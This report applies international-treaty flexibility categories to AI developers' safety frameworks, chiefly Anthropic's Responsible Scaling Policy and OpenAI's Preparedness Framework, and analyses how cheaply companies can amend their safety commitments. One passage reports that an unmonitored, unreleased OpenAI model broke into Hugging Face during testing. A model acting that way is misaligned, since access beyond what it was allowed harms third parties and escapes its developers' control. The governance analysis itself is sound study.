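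### Coding version 3.4

The table applies the treaty categories to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. The verdicts are this report's own, since Koremenos, Helfer and the other researchers described earlier coded treaties. The verdicts on waivers and reservations follow closely from the definitions, but those on competitor clauses and reported departures are easier to dispute.

| Treaty category | Nearest passage in version 3.4 | Verdict | Reason, or change needed |
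|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Anthropic may redact Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons | Fits | It always limits the duty to publish, so Anthropic does not have to suspend anything |
| Escape clause | Duties that depend on competitors | Fits after a change | The trigger switches duties on, not off |
| Derogation | Departures from described safeguards, which Anthropic reports later | Fits after a change | Record that notice comes afterwards and that no emergency is necessary |
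| Waiver | Board and Trust approval of some Risk Reports | Does not fit | No other party releases Anthropic from an obligation |
| Reservation | A statement that Anthropic cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations | Does not fit | The author can leave out whatever it does not want to promise |
| Duration | No end date for the policy; target dates for Roadmap goals | Fits | Code the policy and the goals separately |
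| Scheduled review | A roughly yearly outside review of procedure | Fits | Record that it covers Anthropic's conduct, not the policy's wording |
| Planned renegotiation | None | Does not fit | Nobody else has to agree to new terms |
| Amendment | The Board approves changes in consultation with the Trust | Fits after a change | Record who must consent |
| Withdrawal | None, but Anthropic could repeal the policy | Fits after a change | Code as repeal, with zero notice unless the law or the text sets a period |

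The competitor clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework fits the escape category well. It let the company lower safeguards that would otherwise have applied, and the company itself judged whether a competitor had created a serious risk. OpenAI's competitor clause fits for the same reason. Neither clause has an end date, so a coder should enter "no end" where a trade safeguard would have a number of years.

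Unlike version 2.2, version 3.4 has competitor clauses that add duties to a lower starting point. When such a duty lapses, Anthropic does not have to suspend any commitment. Coding these clauses as escape clauses would put both versions in the same category despite this difference. "Conditional obligation with a self-judged trigger" would be more accurate.

Anthropic's reports on its departures from described safeguards resemble the notices that states send when they derogate from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The content is fairly similar, since Anthropic must explain what each noteworthy departure meant for the overall level of risk. The timing differs, because a state must give notice immediately. If Anthropic switched off a safeguard for two weeks in September and reported it in December, readers could judge the decision but could not respond while the safeguard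 was off.

The promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections is version 3.4's closest equivalent to the Covenant's list of protected rights, but its status is unclear. It appears in a table column that a footnote describes as an overview of commitments "drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". The other sections do not repeat the promise, though a related document may. A careful coder would mark the protected obligations as "disputed".

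**Waivers and reservations.** The Trust can reject a Risk Report that relies mainly on marginal risk. COIL's separate code for prior approval describes this power better than a waiver does. The power is a little like a waiver because the Trust can refuse, but the Trust is approving an assessment of risk, not excusing Anthropic from a rule, and the people whom the rule protects have no vote. Reservations would become relevant only if a company joined a text that others had helped to write and tried to exclude part of it.

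**Repeal.** A company is free to stop following its safety framework even if the framework has no repeal clause, unlike a state, which normally can't leave a treaty that lacks a withdrawal clause. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", so the default code for a framework that doesn't mention repeal should be "permitted, no notice".

Repealing the Responsible Scaling Policy might not breach California's SB 53 either, because Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, but OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and applies parts of it in the new document. Repealing the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably create more legal work for OpenAI than repealing the Responsible Scaling Policy would for Anthropic.

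### Free amendment changes what the other codes mean

Treaty A, described earlier, bound a new member for twelve years unless others agreed to release it. Suppose its drafters added one sentence: "Any party may rewrite its own obligations, with effect on the same day." A member could then drop an obligation immediately, even though the escape and withdrawal clauses would be as strict as before. A coder who recorded those clauses accurately would still overstate how firmly the treaty binds its members.

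In general, the earliest date on which an author can lawfully stop performing depends on the fastest route:

time to release = min(time to escape, time to amend, time to repeal)

Anthropic can amend its policy as soon as the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Board agree on a new text. Once the company wants to change a promise in the policy, that promise can bind it only for as long as reaching this agreement takes, whatever conditions the clause contains.

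A government that rarely invokes a trade safeguard may rarely need relief, or may find the safeguard burdensome to use. A company that never invokes its competitor clause may have rewritten the rule instead, so the unused clause is not evidence of restraint. Researchers who count how often developers use these clauses also need to count the amendments that made using them unnecessary.

Demanding promises are also weaker evidence of serious intent in a framework than in a treaty. Baccini and colleagues measured the depth of trade agreements by counting commitments that governments could not remove alone. A company that can delete a promise later gives up little by making it, so two frameworks with equal depth scores may differ greatly in how much the companies behind them have risked.

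A safeguard in one clause may be lost when the document is amended. For example, the Board could amend the policy to remove the Trust's veto over some Risk Reports, even if the Trust objected. This is less likely because the Trust appoints some of the directors, but the wording does not prevent it.

For each important protection, a coder should therefore check whether it also covers its own removal. A rule that safeguards may be weakened only after 90 days' notice offers little protection unless the company must also give that notice before deleting the rule or shortening the notice period. Otherwise, the company could delete the rule today and weaken the safeguards immediately.

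The ordinary codes are still useful because they describe what the company must do while the current text is in force. Those obligations determine what counts as a breach, which matters for penalties under SB 53 and for staff complaints. Anthropic must update its Board on such complaints every quarter.

### What a near-zero cost predicts

In the worked example of Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government gains 1 by departing from a rule in an ordinary year and 10 in a shock year, and loses 8 if the departure is a breach. If using the escape clause loses it between 1 and 8, the government uses the clause only in shock years, as intended. A company that loses only 0.1 by amending the rule will amend it even in an ordinary year, for a net gain of 0.9, and will never use an escape clause that loses it 4.

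Outsiders also learn less from a company's actions when it gives up little for relief. If a company gives up 4, relief must be worth at least 4 to it, but a company that gives up only 0.1 might be facing either a crisis or a minor inconvenience.

Amendment can be attractive even when it costs more than escape, because a company that has amended a rule does not have to pay again the next year. Suppose escape costs 3 a year and amendment costs 5 once, and that future years count as much as the present one:

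| How long the pressure lasts | Escape every year | Amend once | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Two years | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The company should use an escape clause if the pressure lasts one year and amend its framework if it lasts two. Competition between AI developers is closer to the second case because it is unlikely to end after one bad year. A clause designed for temporary shocks is therefore a poor fit, and a company facing such competition would probably rewrite its rules even if amending them were fairly difficult.

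Anthropic's record partly fits this prediction. It lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline, and it amended its policy to drop its commitment to pause instead of using the competitor clause. The pause commitment is a weak test, though, because Anthropic may have chosen amendment only because the conditions for escape had not arisen, rather than because amendment was easier.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the idea that a developer loses almost nothing by rewriting its framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework because it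 no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. If OpenAI had wanted only to escape the framework's requirements, it could have raised the threshold before deciding whether Astra had crossed it.

OpenAI applied its existing threshold to Astra instead of waiting for a new one. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks later, states that the model met that threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards. Constantin reported that OpenAI had already taken other precautions by pausing training for about two weeks and requiring a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed.

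The case does not prove that OpenAI would have found it difficult to amend its framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models, which it had not been monitoring, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have wanted stronger safeguards whatever its framework required. The gain from departing from the rule may have been negative, in which case OpenAI would not have amended the rule even if doing so were easy. The same could explain Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models in November 2026, which no rule required. Ease of amendment predicts what companies will do only when they want to depart from a rule.

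### The costs that remain

Nobody has measured what it costs a developer to amend its framework, but the cost is clearly not zero.

Publishing a revised policy takes little work, but it lets critics compare versions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section that lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including the revised thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A reader who missed the policy's own change log could still find them there.

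Board approval takes time and involves people who can refuse. Its value depends on how independent the directors are. If they generally agree with management, the requirement adds only delay, but it would be coded the same way as approval by an independent board.

**Staff** can discourage unpopular changes. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies take an interest in the practice when candidates tell them this. If he is right, Anthropic would lose recruits by dropping such a practice. Amodei calls these effects "very strong" but offers no figures, and as chief executive he has an obvious reason to believe that good conduct benefits the company.

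SB 53 requires companies to explain material changes to any framework it covers. This requirement is probably more burdensome for a company whose legal document depends on its voluntary one, as OpenAI's does, than for a company that keeps the two separate.

Damage to **reputation** may be the greatest harm a company suffers for going back on a central promise, as the loss of trust over Anthropic's pledge to pause suggests. But Williams and Freund took a more favourable view once they had studied the new policy, so a company can apparently reduce the damage by explaining itself and offering something in return. This is better if the explanation has to be honest than if it only has to be persuasive.

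A company can also make many changes at once and face one round of criticism for all of them. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories and dropped its references to cyber operations. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy didn't explain these changes. They would have been harder to overlook if the revision had made no others.

The penalty for amending a framework therefore seems to depend on how many people notice. It may be almost zero for revising a testing interval and large for deleting a famous promise. In the worked example, the penalty would fall below the lower limit of 1 for many technical rules, which the author would change whenever they became inconvenient, and within the useful range for a few well-known commitments. Technical rules can matter as much as those commitments, because the definition of a threshold determines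 when the promised safeguards apply.

### Six questions to add

Treaty coders can take some facts for granted that a coder of frameworks has to record. A treaty amendment needs the consent of other states, for example, and the old text does not vanish from a government's website. These six questions would cover most of the gap:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Whose consent does a change need? | Management only; a company body; an outside body that the company must consult; an outside body that can refuse |
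| How many days must pass between publication and effect? | A number; publication may come afterwards; not stated |
| Must the author give reasons? | No; for the revision as a whole; for each change |
| Which direction may a change take? | Stronger only; either; either, with extra steps for weakening; disputed |
| What happens to models already assessed? | The old result stands; the author reassesses them by a set date; the old result lapses; not stated |
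| Does the author keep old versions public? | No; yes; yes, with changes marked |

For each question, coders should record what the text requires separately from what the author has done. For example, Anthropic keeps its earlier policies on its website, but version 3.4 of its policy commits it only to keeping the current version there and logging the differences. The company could remove the old texts without breaking its policy, so a coder who looked only at the website would record a promise the company has not made.

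The coder needs to record the direction of change separately for each subject, because one revision can strengthen some rules and weaken others. In April 2025 OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The coder would enter "weaker" for that subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, and the rules for each could have become stronger or weaker.

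When a developer changes a threshold, it matters how the new framework treats models the developer has already assessed. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under a framework it was already rewriting. The new version could keep that rating, require another assessment or redefine the level so that Astra no longer reaches it. If the level is redefined this way, OpenAI could relax its safeguards even though the model had not changed. Coders should give the treatment of assessed models as much weight as the similar treaty question of which obligations survive withdrawal.

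### Two clauses coded

Version 3.4 has separate rules for changing the policy and for changing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's list of safety goals. The table codes what the text requires for each.

| Question | Changing the policy | Changing the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The Board must approve; the company must consult the Trust | Management only; the Board and the Trust receive the Roadmap |
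| Days before effect | 0 | Not stated |
| Reasons | No, only a record of the differences | Not at the time, but the next Risk Report must address the changes |
| Direction | Either | Either, but Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it |
| Models already assessed | Not stated in the clause | Does not apply |
| Old versions | Only the current version | Yes |

The policy has stronger protection on consent, as we would expect of the more important document, but the Roadmap has stronger protection on direction and on old versions. Anthropic archives the Roadmap's former goals with their target dates, so readers can check whether it met them. The company could easily extend the Roadmap's two protections to the policy.

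"Not stated" is a correct answer to the question about assessed models, but another part of the policy partly answers that question. Each Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model and discuss whether Anthropic believes the model has crossed the relevant thresholds, so a deployed model will normally be checked against any revised threshold within about six months. The best rule is probably to code the clause by itself and add a second entry for the document as a whole.

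Two coders could disagree about some of these answers. One might code the Trust as an outside body because it is not part of management, while another might code it as a company body because Anthropic created it. The glossary would need a rule for this before coding began, perhaps that a body counts as outside only if the company cannot abolish it or change its powers on its own. With so few frameworks, each disagreement would also affect the results a lot, so a project should publish the individual answers as well as the average rate of agreement.

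### Can theories about bargaining states explain a text with no counterparty?

The research described earlier explains treaty clauses mostly as the result of bargains between states. An AI developer writes its framework alone, so one could reasonably object that none of this research applies.

The objection is partly right. The conjecture that distribution problems lead to flexibility does not apply to frameworks, because the company has no co-author with whom to divide gains. The conjecture about the number of parties does not apply either. Frameworks also have no equivalent of the compensation and retaliation that constrain the use of trade safeguards. Finding that frameworks are more flexible than treaties would not support any of these theories, because the theories do not cover frameworks.

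But the coding does not depend on the theories. For example, a notice period of zero days gives outsiders no time to respond, whether or not anyone negotiated it.

The commitment problem also depends less on bargaining than the others, because it concerns a government that wants to bind its own successors, as Mauritius did. *The Continent of International Law* reports that coders found commitment problems in 18 percent of the 145 agreements. Koremenos takes this as support for the idea that governments use international law to solve domestic problems. A developer's present leaders may similarly want to bind future leaders who face more commercial pressure.

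But Mauritius made its promise in a treaty with France, which could object if a later government broke it. If a company's leaders want to bind their successors, the theory predicts that they will look for someone outside the company who can hold it to its promise. There is some evidence that Anthropic is doing this. In version 3.4, it suggests that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei calls for legislation and reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The most direct solution would be to give an outsider a veto over amendments to its policy, which Anthropic has not yet done.

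Competitors matter too, although they do not sign the framework. *The Continent of International Law* summarises Lisa Martin's distinction between kinds of cooperation problem. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, could describe AI development. In an assurance game, each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are, but it is hard to know whether they are.

Suppose a company gets 4 points if it and its competitor are both careful, 2 if both are careless, and 0 if it alone is careful. If it gets 3 points for being careless while its competitor is careful, it would lose a point by abandoning a promise to match a careful competitor, so the promise can survive even though the company is free to rewrite it. If it gets 5 points instead, it would gain a point by rewriting the promise, so a promise that is very easy to amend will not last.

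Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game. Martin argues that shared norms help in such a game because they convey information, and published Risk Reports could also convey information. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would need outside enforcement as well as better information.

Coders cannot tell from a framework's text which situation its author is in, so one group would have to research the problem and another code the clauses, as in COIL.
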